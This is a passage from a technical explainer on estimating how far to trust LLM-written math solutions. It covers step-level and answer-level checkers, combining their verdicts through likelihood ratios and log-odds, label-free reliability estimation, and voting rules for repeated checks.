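| gpt-oss-120b | 5.5% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 20.3% | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 56.3% | 97.6% | 41.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 89.9% | 97.6% | 83.5% | 1.2 |

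If a solution had an even chance of being correct, a pass from GPT-5 would raise that chance to 93%. In this set, only about one solution in five was correct, and 36 of the 46 solutions GPT-5 passed were correct, or 78%. These figures are rough because the set had so few correct solutions. Weak checkers fail in a consistent way, by passing almost everything.

The ratios are higher than (1 − f) / m, which would be only 4.4 for GPT-5, mainly because Pandit and colleagues also count every step that builds on an error as wrong. The wrong solutions contain about five wrong steps on average, so the checker has several chances to flag one.

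The false alarms don't look independent either. If they were, only about 58% of correct solutions of average length would pass at GPT-5's false alarm rate, but 86% of correct solutions passed. Perhaps the false alarms cluster in a few solutions or fall mostly on correct steps in wrong solutions. Correct solutions may also be shorter than average. The formula therefore shows which factors matter, but anyone with labelled solutions would do better to count how many whole solutions pass.

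Newer checkers miss fewer errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the errors in Hard2Verify, whereas GPT-5-Mini had caught 67% of the wrong steps in 2025. If a 10% miss rate also held for solutions with a single wrong step, the likelihood ratio of a pass would still be at most 10, even with no false alarms.

Identifying the exact step where a solution goes wrong is harder than detecting that it contains an error. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the first error, it accepted 79% of the correct solutions and named the right step in 63% of the wrong ones. When they instead had it mark every step and took the first one it marked wrong, the average of these two figures rose from 71% to 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more, but the results for weaker models were mixed. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of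 LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the leading models were likewise much better at confirming a correct stretch of reasoning than at diagnosing a flawed one.

Telling a checker to be stricter usually makes it miss fewer errors but reject more correct solutions. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts for Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify. With the stricter prompt, the model found the exact error in 18% of wrong solutions, up from 13%, but accepted 79% of correct solutions, down from 94%.

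They also looked at the critiques that accompanied wrong verdicts. When the checker passed a wrong step, it tended to repeat the faulty line instead of recalculating it, and when it rejected a correct one, it often treated a matter of wording as a mistake. The verdict therefore seemed to come before the analysis. They could shift the verdict by changing the model's internal state just before it wrote about each step. In FARE-20B, a specialised checker, both errors became less common when they made this change only where a separate predictor flagged a need for it. The checker found the exact error in 37% of wrong solutions, up from 29%, and accepted 81% of correct ones, up from 76%.

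Longer reasoning also helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its combined score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75.

### Checking a summary of a long chain

Reasoning models often write thousands of words that include false starts, recalculations and abandoned ideas. A checker that checks every line will flag mistakes that the generator has already corrected. Wu and colleagues' *Outcome-based Process Verifier* (OPV) avoids this by checking a summary. Another model rewrites the reasoning as a short, linear solution that keeps only the steps leading to the answer. OPV then reads the question and the summary, reports the first wrong step and explains why it is wrong.

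To train OPV, Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and sent experts mainly the solutions on which its verdicts varied most. They repeated this over several rounds and collected about 40,000 expert annotations. In the final stage of training, they penalized OPV for a wrong verdict on the whole solution. When it detected an error, they gave it a larger reward the closer the step it named was to the actual error.

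The next table gives pass rates calculated from their reported precision and recall. The checkers had no answer key, and each verdict is the majority vote of eight runs.

| Checker | School competitions: correct / wrong solutions passed | Likelihood ratio | Undergraduate: correct / wrong solutions passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV (32 billion parameters) | 91% / 10% | 9.5 | 73% / 18% | 4.0 |
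| gpt-oss-120b | 85% / 16% | 5.5 | 63% / 26% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 93% / 26% | 3.5 | 64% / 39% | 1.6 |

If a solution to an undergraduate problem has an even chance of being correct, a pass from OPV raises that chance to 80%. OPV flagged 82% of the wrong solutions to these problems, but identified the exact step that was wrong in only 58%. The comparison favours OPV somewhat, because the same annotation rules produced both its training data and the test. A solution that passes may still contain flawed steps, because under these rules the experts did not count a flawed step as an error if two or three sentences would fix it.

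Summarising canweaken the check by introducing errors. Experts read 50 flagged solutions for Wu and colleagues' estimate of invalid reasoning, described earlier. Two were correct and had failed only because their summaries left logical gaps. That test used the summaries that came with the solutions. A summary can also hide a real mistake. Wu and colleagues instruct the summarising model not to add anything that the original doesn't contain, but the user still has to trust that it followed this instruction. If the original chain matters, for instance because someone will reuse its method, it is not enough for the summary to pass.

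### Errors that no single step contains

Some wrong arguments consist entirely of acceptable steps. A solution may restate the question with a condition changed, then solve the new question correctly. Of the 50 flagged solutions that the experts read, 10 altered the problem and 9 added a false condition. A checker can catch this only by comparing the steps with the original question, so every prompt to the checker should include that question.

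Missing cases are harder to find. In one Hard2Verify solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out, and the checker Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general, and the same checker accepted that too. In both examples, the annotators could point to a faulty step. When a proof as a whole omits a case, there is no text to mark as wrong, which Pandit and colleagues acknowledge in their instructions to annotators.

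An argument can also depend on a premise that it never justifies. Wu and colleagues describe a solution that had to minimise an expression in which *a* and *b* play the same role. The solution assumed that the minimum "likely occurs" when *a* = *b*, and reached the right answer. But such an expression can have its minimum where *a* and *b* differ, so the assumption needed a proof, and OPV rejected the step. This solution stated its assumption, but when a premise is left unwritten, a checker that makes the same assumption has no written claim to reject.

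Omissions limit what step-level checks can achieve, because a wrong solution with no wrong step passes as often as a correct one. Suppose that one wrong solution in ten fails only through an omission. With the checker from the worked example, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 3.3 to 2.7. Even if the checker caught every wrong step, the ratio could not exceed 10, which would raise a solution's chance of being correct from 50% to 91%. Balcan and colleagues' theory has the same limit, since it assumes that each step can be judged from the question and the steps before it. It also doesn't by itself guarantee that the steps make progress towards an answer.

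The user therefore needs at least one check on the argument as a whole. Under the checking prompt in *PRISM* (2026), the checker judges each step and, separately, the final answer, and a solution passes only if every verdict is positive. A fuller prompt could have the checker list the cases the question requires and the premises the argument uses before it looks at how the solution handles them.

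### How finely to divide the steps

There is little direct evidence on the best size for a step. Many programs simply split the text at line breaks, which takes little compute but makes the steps depend on how the generator lays out its text. Wu and colleagues prompted their summarising model to produce 5 to 15 steps, or two or three for a very short solution, with each step a meaningful unit of similar depth. Their test solutions averaged about seven steps.

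The formula for a clean pass shows when splitting steps further helps. Suppose the user splits each of ten steps in two. If the false alarm rate stays at 2% per step, the share of correct solutions that pass falls from 82% to 67%. But shorter steps may make errors easier to see. If the miss rate falls from 30% to 20%, the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 3.3 to 4.9. If the miss rate doesn't fall, the split only causes more correct solutions to be rejected. If the false alarm rate instead falls to 1% per step as the steps get shorter, about 82% of correct solutions still pass.

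Very fine steps make some errors hard to place, because the error lies in the connection between lines. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by counting two experts as agreeing if they placed the error within two steps of each other. Even so, all three experts agreed on only 85% of the wrong solutions to school competition problems kept in the test set, and only two agreed on the other 15%. Very fine steps could also produce the extra false alarms that Naik and colleagues saw with strict step-by-step checking.

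When steps are very large, the checker can approve a long paragraph without examining each inference in it, just as it can when it gives a single verdict on the whole solution. Pandit and colleagues removed solutions with only a few long, dense steps from their test. A reasonable starting point is to put one claim and its justification in each step, and to show the checker the whole solution while it judges each step. The user can then try smaller steps on solutions with known errors, and keep them only if the checker catches more of the errors.

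## Combining the two verdicts into one probability

An answer-level check and a step-level check tend to miss different errors, so running both can give more confidence than running only the better one.

| Error in the solution | Answer-level check | Step-level check |
|---|---|---|
| A slip that changes the answer | Can catch it by solving the problem again or comparing solutions | Can catch it at the step where it occurs |
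| A misreading of the question | Can catch it if the checker solves the original question itself | Often misses it, because the later steps follow correctly |
| An omitted case or unstated premise | Can catch it if the omission changes the answer | Often misses it, because there is no text to flag |
| A right answer from invalid reasoning | Misses it when comparing only final answers | Can catch it |
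| A mistake that both checkers also make | Misses it | Misses it |

How much the fourth row matters depends on the task. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 model-written solutions to 79 hard physics questions and had physicists and other models look for the first false step in each. They found errors in 107 solutions, 24 of which still reached the right answer. Only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the others, the model had repaired the mistake, made a false side remark, or made a slip that didn't change the result.

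*GRACE* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text, where lucky answers are more common than in maths. There, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few such mismatches on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, because having so many possible answers makes it hard to reach the right one by chance.

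Combining the two checks requires a single definition of "correct." In the calculations below, a correct solution has sound steps and the right answer.

### Two passes in the standard case

Suppose that half of a generator's answers are correct. An answer-level check passes 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so its pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 80%. The user then runs the ten-step check from the previous section, whose pass has a ratio of 3.27. If the two checks' errors are independent given correctness, the ratios multiply:

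odds after two passes = 1 × 4 × 3.27 ≈ 13 to 1, or 93%

The two checks are independent given correctness if, among correct answers, passing one does not change the chance of passing the other, and the same is true among wrong answers.

These invented rates are fairly realistic. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the physics solutions without an answer key, it passed 82% of the clean ones and 23% of the flawed ones, a ratio of 3.6. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 96% and 27%, a ratio of 3.5.

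The next table gives every combination of verdicts for the standard case. The last column changes only the base rate.

| Answer check | Step check | Share of answers, if half are correct | Chance correct, if half are | Chance correct, if one in twenty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 35% | 93% | 41% |
| Pass | Reject | 15% | 49% | 5% |
| Reject | Pass | 18% | 45% | 4% |
| Reject | Reject | 32% | 6% | 0.3% |

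Requiring both passes has a price, since only 65% of the correct answers get them.

### When correct answers are rare

If only one answer in twenty is correct, an answer that passes the same two checks has a 41% chance of being correct. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 are correct and 1,900 are wrong. About 65 of the correct answers pass both checks, but so do about 95 of the wrong ones. To reach 93% from this base rate, the user would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 instead of 13.

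High confidence in answers to easy problems therefore doesn't justify the same confidence in answers to hard ones, even if the checkers work equally well on both. Often they don't work equally well, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that checkers reject many more correct answers as problems get harder. If the answer check passed 40% of correct answers instead of 80%, with the same false acceptance rate, its ratio would fall to 2 and the 41% would fall to 26%.

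The remedy is to estimate the base rate and the error rates separately for problems of different difficulty. A user who reports one figure for a mixed set will be overconfident about the hard problems and underconfident about the easy ones.

### When the verdicts conflict

In the standard case, conflicting verdicts almost cancel out. They leave the chance of a correct answer at 49% or 45%, close to where it started. The verdicts conflict for a third of all answers.

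A step-level rejection is weaker evidence against a long solution than against a short one. When a forty-step solution passes the answer-level check but fails the step-level check, it still has a 72% chance of being correct, compared with 49% for a ten-step solution.

The reasons behind the verdicts can help to settle a conflict:

- **The answer passes but a step fails.** The user can examine the flagged step, which takes less work than reading the whole solution. The flag may be a false alarm, a harmless slip or a sign that the answer was lucky.
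- **The answer fails but every step passes.** This is the pattern that a misreading or an omission would produce, so the user should compare the opening steps with the question and list the cases it requires. The answer checker may also have made a mistake in its own solution, which is a common cause of false rejections on hard problems.

If this doesn't settle the matter, the answer is a candidate for escalation, meaning that it goes to a strong check.

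### Why adding log-odds beats averaging scores

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms:

log-odds after the checks = log-odds of the base rate + log of the answer ratio + log of the step ratio

For two passes in the standard case, this is 0 + 1.39 + 1.18 = 2.57, which again corresponds to odds of 13 to 1. If each check instead gives a calibrated probability, both probabilities already include the base rate, so the user has to subtract it once:

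log-odds after the checks = log-odds of score 1 + log-odds of score 2 − log-odds of the base rate

Suppose both checks give a calibrated score of 0.8. Their average is 0.8 whatever the base rate. If their errors are independent, the correct combined probability is 94% when half of all answers are correct and 98% when a fifth are. When 90% of answers are correct, it is only 64%, because each score of 0.8 is below the base rate and is therefore mild evidence against the answer.

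Averaging also dilutes strong evidence. At an even base rate, calibrated scores of 0.99 and 0.4 average to about 0.70, but they combine to a probability of 0.985 because 0.4 is only weak evidence against the answer.

Averaging uncalibrated scores also gives a checker that spreads its scores from 0 to 1 much more influence on the result than one that puts everything near 0.9, even if the second is more accurate.

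Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) found in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* that adding the logarithms of uncalibrated scores isn't enough either. They had a model rate each step of a medical diagnosis against a clinical guideline, using the same "Yes" or "No" readout as the cookie checker. They then added up the log-odds of these ratings, giving earlier steps less weight, and used 100 labelled cases to convert the sum into a probability that the final diagnosis was correct.

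In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the conversion reduced the calibration error from 0.223 to 0.036 and left the ranking of cases almost unchanged. High confidence was still hard to reach. With a 30-billion-parameter model and three guidelines per case, 13% of the diagnoses in the more confident half were wrong. The test set had equal numbers of right and wrong diagnoses, so a hospital would have to adjust the probabilities to its own rate of correct diagnoses.

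*Logistic regression*, the kind of method used for the conversion, also suits combining an answer check with a step check. It learns a weight for each check's log-odds from labelled cases. If the two checks largely repeat each other, it can learn smaller weights, whereas simply adding the log-odds counts the shared evidence twice.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Users often have thousands of verdicts but few answers that they know to be right or wrong. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this situation, which infers how reliable each checker is from the pattern of agreement. The unknowns are the base rate and two pass rates for each checker, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The method estimates them in a loop:

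1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of checkers that passed it.
2. Use these probabilities as fractional labels. An answer with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of a wrong one. From these counts, compute the base rate and each checker's pass rates.
3. Apply Bayes' rule with the new rates to recompute the probability for every answer.
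4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A simpler calculation shows how checkers' accuracy can be worked out from how often they agree. Suppose three independent checkers are each as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. Checkers A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Because the checkers are independent, each result is the product of two checkers' skills, where skill is twice the accuracy minus 1. A's skill squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its skill is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

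The accuracies then determine the weights. A verdict from A gives odds of 9 to 1, while one from C gives only 2.3 to 1. Two checkers like C that agree give combined odds of 5.4 to 1, so A's verdict should prevail if they both contradict it.

The method needs at least three checkers. Two yes-or-no checkers produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies give only three independent numbers for estimating five unknowns. Three checkers give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Someone with only one answer check and one step check therefore needs to label some cases or add another checker.

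The verdicts alone also aren't enough to rule out a reversed solution, in which the answers labeled correct are wrong and the checkers rated best are the worst. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) picks the version that agrees with the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested a simplified version with nine small language models that answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. They gave each model one reliability figure and combined the answers from repeated samples:

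| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the nine models | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, using how often each model gave each answer | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights learned from labels | 76.2% |
| Weights learned from agreement alone | 76.9% |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable, so labels did not clearly help in choosing the weights. Labels were still needed to determine how much to trust the result. The method gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% of them were correct. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the method counted eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. Both probably contributed to the overconfidence. A user can rely on such a method to rank answers, but its probabilities need to be calibrated on labelled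 cases before a figure like 99% is credible.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) argues that a small labeling budget is better spent on calibrating all the available judges than on selecting a smaller panel.

### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, the best-known application of this idea to checking. Weaver uses 33 openly available scoring models and judges to select one of the 100 solutions that a generator writes for each question.

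Weaver first rescales each checker's scores and converts them into passes and rejections. It sets the cut-offs and the base rate using labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten. It then drops checkers that pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless the base rate makes that plausible. In one comparison, this kind of filtering raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

Weaver estimates the remaining checkers' pass rates from how often each pair of checkers gives each combination of verdicts. It chooses the rates that would best reproduce those frequencies if the checkers' verdicts were independent given whether the solution is correct. It then applies Bayes' rule to each solution and selects the one most likely to be correct.

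Saad-Falcon and colleagues chose this approach because learning the weights directly requires many labels. When every answer was labeled, weighted combinations beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but their accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when only 1% of the labels were available.

They reported an average accuracy of 87.7% for Weaver with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for a perfect checker. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) later re-ran the code and found several typos in the published tables. The next table uses their corrected figures and averages calculated from them.

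| Test | First solution | Majority vote | Plain average of all checkers | Weaver | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 78.0% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 42.3% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 75.3% |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 82.6% | 84.1% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
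| Average | 68.2% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 85.7% | 90.5% |

Weaver gains 13 points over majority voting and closes nearly three quarters of the gap to a perfect checker. But a plain average of the same checkers, with scores rescaled for each question, already gains about 10 of those points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having many checkers, and the weights add about three points. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported only 69.1% for a plain average, but they used just ten scoring models from the top of a public ranking.)

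The remaining gap is largest where correct answers are scarce. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one correct solution in 100 attempts on 95% of GPQA Diamond questions, but Weaver selected a correct one on only 46.5%. The 95% overstates the model's ability, since 100 attempts at a multiple-choice question will usually include the right letter by luck.

Lee and colleagues also tried a much harder set of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered each question 50 times, and seven models checked the answers. Picking an answer at random was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a plain average of the checkers' scores and 51.2% for Weaver. Their own method, FUSE, reached 54.3% without any labels. Every question had at least one correct answer among the 50, so a perfect checker would have scored 100%. Newer models would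 probably do better, but on this set the best of these methods beat random choice by only 2.2 percentage points.

Plain averaging can also be the right choice. It scored 63.8% on 123 olympiad problems, using nine checkers of similar strength whose errors were close to independent. FUSE matched this, and Weaver scored 62.1%.

All these figures measure how often the selected solution is right. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular solution needs to know whether Weaver's probability for that solution is accurate, which these figures don't measure.

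### Combining answer agreement with step scores

A few papers from 2026 combine the two levels of checking directly. *MedPRMBench* (2026) used a process reward model for medical reasoning to weight votes. Three generators each wrote 64 solutions to each exam question. Each solution's vote counted in proportion to its lowest step score, and the answer with the largest total won. This beat plain voting by only 0.24 to 1.10 points. Selecting the solution with the best step score, without voting, was unreliable.

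Combining the two checks gives a clearer benefit in training. *PRIME* (2026) rewarded models for consistent reasoning as well as a correct final answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% with answer-only rewards to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores can reward fluent but wrong solutions. It adjusts the scores separately for solutions with right and wrong answers, so a wrong solution gains nothing if the scorer rates wrong solutions too highly in general.

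Both training methods use information about whether the final answer is right, which the user of a new answer doesn't have. They show that the steps contain information that the final answer lacks, but they don't show how likely an answer is to be right once it has passed both checks.

### Testing whether the errors are independent

The 93% in the standard case depends on the checkers' errors being independent, given whether the answer is correct. If the checkers tend to pass the same wrong answers, the true figure is lower.

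Users can undermine the independence of the two checks by telling the step checker in the prompt that the answer has passed. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models 82 solutions with wrong answers and described each wrong answer as "known correct". Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27% of these solutions, down from 84% when it saw no reference answer, and Fable 5 flagged 19%, down from 83%. In 177 cases where a model had previously identified the exact first error, it now passed the solution 55% of the time.

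Conversely, when the researchers paired sound solutions with a false reference answer, the models flagged far more of them, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning. The two checks should therefore run without access to each other's verdicts. Otherwise the second verdict partly repeats the first, and multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice.

Testing for independence requires answers labelled as correct or wrong. If the two checks are independent within each group, the share of answers that pass both should be close to the product of the two pass rates. Testing all the answers together would be misleading, because two good checks often agree just because both are right.

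In the standard case, the answer check passes 20% of wrong answers and the step check passes 25%, so 5% should pass both if the checks' errors are independent. That is 10 out of 200 labelled wrong answers. Chance alone would move this number by about 3 in either direction, so 12 would be unremarkable, while 20 would be strong evidence of shared errors. With only 50 wrong answers, the expected number is 2.5, which is too small for a useful test.

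The user should also run the test separately for easy and hard problems. Two checks may be independent within each group but look dependent when the groups are combined, because both reject more correct answers when the problems are hard.

With only two checks, the user can calculate the likelihood ratio of a double pass from the same labelled cases without assuming that the checks' errors are independent. The ratio is the share of correct answers that pass both checks divided by the share of wrong answers that do. If 20 of the 200 wrong answers passed both, the ratio would be about 6.5 instead of 13, and an answer that passed both would have an 87% chance of being correct.

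Direct counting is impossible for large panels because 33 checkers can produce more than eight billion combinations of verdicts. Independence is usually a poor assumption for such panels. Lee and colleagues found large correlations between some of Weaver's scoring models, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. An older method that assumes independence throughout did worse than a plain average in seven of ten comparisons. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges explicitly.

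FUSE includes a partial test, needing no labels, of whether checkers are independent given correctness. It measures how strongly the verdicts vary together within each pair of checkers and within each group of three. If every group of three meets the assumption, the ratio of a group's figure to the figure for two of its members depends only on the third member. Large differences between ratios with the same third member show that the assumption is false, and FUSE adjusts each checker's cut-off to reduce them. Small differences don't prove independence, so a user who wants to rely on a high probability still needs labelled wrong answers.

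## Repeating checks and redoing failed steps

In the standard case, an answer that passes both checks has a 93% chance of being correct. A user who needs higher confidence can repeat the checks and combine the verdicts, or send rejected steps back to the generator for another attempt. Either method can greatly raise confidence, waste computation, or make the result worse.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

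In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries that decide by majority vote. It assumes that every juror has the same chance of being right and that the jurors err independently. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as jurors are added. If it is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so the best jury is a single person.

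The step checker in the standard case catches 70% of wrong steps. A majority of three independent runs would catch 78% of them, and a majority of 21 would catch 97%. If the checker caught only 40% of wrong steps, the same majorities would catch 35% and 17%.

Condorcet's theorem takes for granted that someone counts the votes correctly. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, drops that assumption. The basic design feeds the same information into three identical machines and sends their outputs to a component that reports the majority. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority component fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

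ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. With η at 10% and ε at 1%, the error falls to 3.7%. Tripling the whole arrangement again reduces it to 1.4%, but further repetition can't reduce it below 1%, because the output is never more reliable than the last component. If ε is one sixth or more, repetition raises the error towards 50%.

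Those figures describe the most favourable wiring. Von Neumann's method for making any machine reliable needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of components for every extra layer of the machine, which made it impractical. A second design avoided the limit set by the last component by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires and reading a signal only when most of the bundle agreed. It had to keep shuffling the wires so their errors stayed independent.

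When the voters are language models, ordinary code can count their verdicts almost without error, so the last component is rarely a problem unless a model merges the verdicts instead. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model rewrites a proof as self-contained modules and checks each one. Another model call then decides which objections matter, since some concern only typos or harmless ambiguities. A mistake in that call can undo correct work in all the earlier calls. The method reduces this risk by running the whole procedure several times, including the merging, and rejecting the proof if any run rejects it.

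### Choosing a voting rule

If the step checker runs three times on every step, the strictest rule accepts a step only if all three runs pass it. The most lenient rule accepts a step if at least one run passes it, and majority voting falls between the two. The table applies these rules to the standard case, in which the checker has a 2% false alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, each solution has ten steps, and half of the solutions are correct. The last row adds a rule for five runs.

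| Rule for each step | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Correct solutions that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance correct after a pass | Chance correct if the answer check passes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 30% | 82% | 3.3 | 77% | 93% |
| Three runs, reject if all object | under 0.001% | 66% | nearly 100% | 1.5 | 60% | 86% |
| Three runs, majority | 0.1% | 22% | 99% | 4.6 | 82% | 95% |
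| Three runs, reject if any objects | 5.9% | 2.7% | 55% | 35 | 97% | 99.3% |
| Five runs, reject if two or more object | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96% | 32 | 97% | 99.2% |

If a solution is rejected whenever any run flags an error, the combined ratio is the single-run ratio raised to the power of the number of runs, so three runs give 3.27³, or about 35. Together with the answer check, this increases confidence from 93% with one run to 99.3% with three. But a correct ten-step solution must now pass 30 checks without a false alarm, and only 55% of correct solutions do.

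Majority voting keeps 99% of the correct solutions but barely improves the evidence, because it gives a pass and an objection equal weight. This checker objects to 70% of wrong steps and 2% of correct ones, so an objection multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by 35, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 3.3. One objection therefore cancels about three passes. If two runs pass a step and one objects, the three verdicts together multiply the odds that the step is wrong by about three, but a majority vote accepts it.

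With five runs, four passes outweigh one objection but three passes do not outweigh two, which is why the rule in the last row does so well. It needs 50 calls for a ten-step solution instead of 30, but it recovers most of the correct solutions that the strict rule rejects. A majority vote can also match the strict rule's ratio of 35, but it needs 21 runs per step.

The right rule for combining repeated checks depends on the checker's error rates, so the user has to measure them first. If the rates were reversed, with a 30% false alarm rate and a 2% miss rate, only 3% of correct ten-step solutions would pass a single run. Rejecting a step only if all three runs object would raise that to 76%, and a correct solution would still be about 17 times as likely to pass as one with a single wrong step.

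All these figures assume that the runs err independently, which several runs of one model often don't, as the next section explains.

### How the strict rule performs on real proofs

The rules also differ in practice. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared majority voting with rejection on any objection, using human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. They counted a solution as correct only if it had full marks. Adding runs hardly changed the results of majority voting but steadily improved those of rejection on any objection.

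This may be because a majority vote helps only with errors that most runs notice, as Condorcet's theorem implies, and most runs often miss subtle errors in proofs. On the Hard2Verify proofs described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 56% of wrong steps. If its runs were independent and every step were equally hard, a majority vote of three runs would miss 59% of wrong steps, while rejecting a step when any of the three runs objects would miss 18%.

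Reading a proof in progressively smaller parts uses extra calls more efficiently than repeating the same full reading. Huang and colleagues had the model read the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it found an error. This takes at most seven calls, and proofs with obvious errors are rejected after the first. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 solutions, a single reading accepted 92% of the correct solutions and about 34% of the wrong ones, while the progressive method accepted 85% and 18%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance rose from 2.7 to 4.6. If a solution initially has an even chance of being correct, acceptance raises that chance to 82% instead of 73%, a useful but modest gain for up to seven times as many calls.

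The loss of correct solutions may be smaller than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues read a sample of solutions that graders had given full marks but the progressive method had rejected. In 9 of GPT-5's 20 cases, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another 9 objections concerned minor slips, and 2 were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The researchers were judging their own method, but the contrast between the models is large. The strict rule suits a checker whose objections are usually valid, which a user can assess by reading twenty of them.

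### Voting on the steps themselves

A fixed number of runs spends as much on an easy step as on a doubtful one. *First-to-ahead-by-k voting* avoids this by drawing samples until one candidate has k more votes than any other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, the samples are independent, and all the wrong samples agree on one alternative, which is the worst case. The right candidate then wins with probability

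1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each vote for a candidate multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), and each vote for its rival divides them by the same amount. Only the lead matters, so 5 votes to 0 is the same evidence as 20 to 15. If p is 0.8, each vote for a candidate multiplies its odds by 4, and a lead of five gives odds of 1,024 to 1. A four-step argument like the one in the cookie problem would then have all its steps right with probability 99.6%, compared with 41% without voting. This takes a little over eight samples per step on average.

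Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A small model without extended reasoning, gpt-4.1-mini, made each move in a separate call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. With k = 3, MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

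At about one error per thousand calls, which is roughly this model's rate, a single pass would contain around a thousand mistakes. The margin needed to prevent them is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To complete s steps with probability t, the user needs a k of at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

With p at 0.999 and a target of 95%, a million steps need k = 3 and a billion steps need k = 4. Even if one call in ten were wrong, k = 8 would be enough for a million steps.

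The calls' errors were not fully independent. After the first two votes, more steps had two wrong votes than chance would produce, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted responses were more likely to be wrong. The error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once responses passed about 700 tokens. MAKER discarded both kinds of response and drew new ones, which removed some of the coinciding errors.

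The result is impressive, but two features limit what it shows about checking an argument. First, MAKER votes on the steps the model produces and has no checker, so the program has to recognise when two outputs are the same. That is easy for a puzzle move but hard for a step in a proof, where many different next steps can be valid. Second, the prompts contained the strategy, so the experiment shows that voting can make a model carry out a known procedure reliably, and voting would make it carry out a wrong procedure just as reliably.

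### Steps on which more votes do not help

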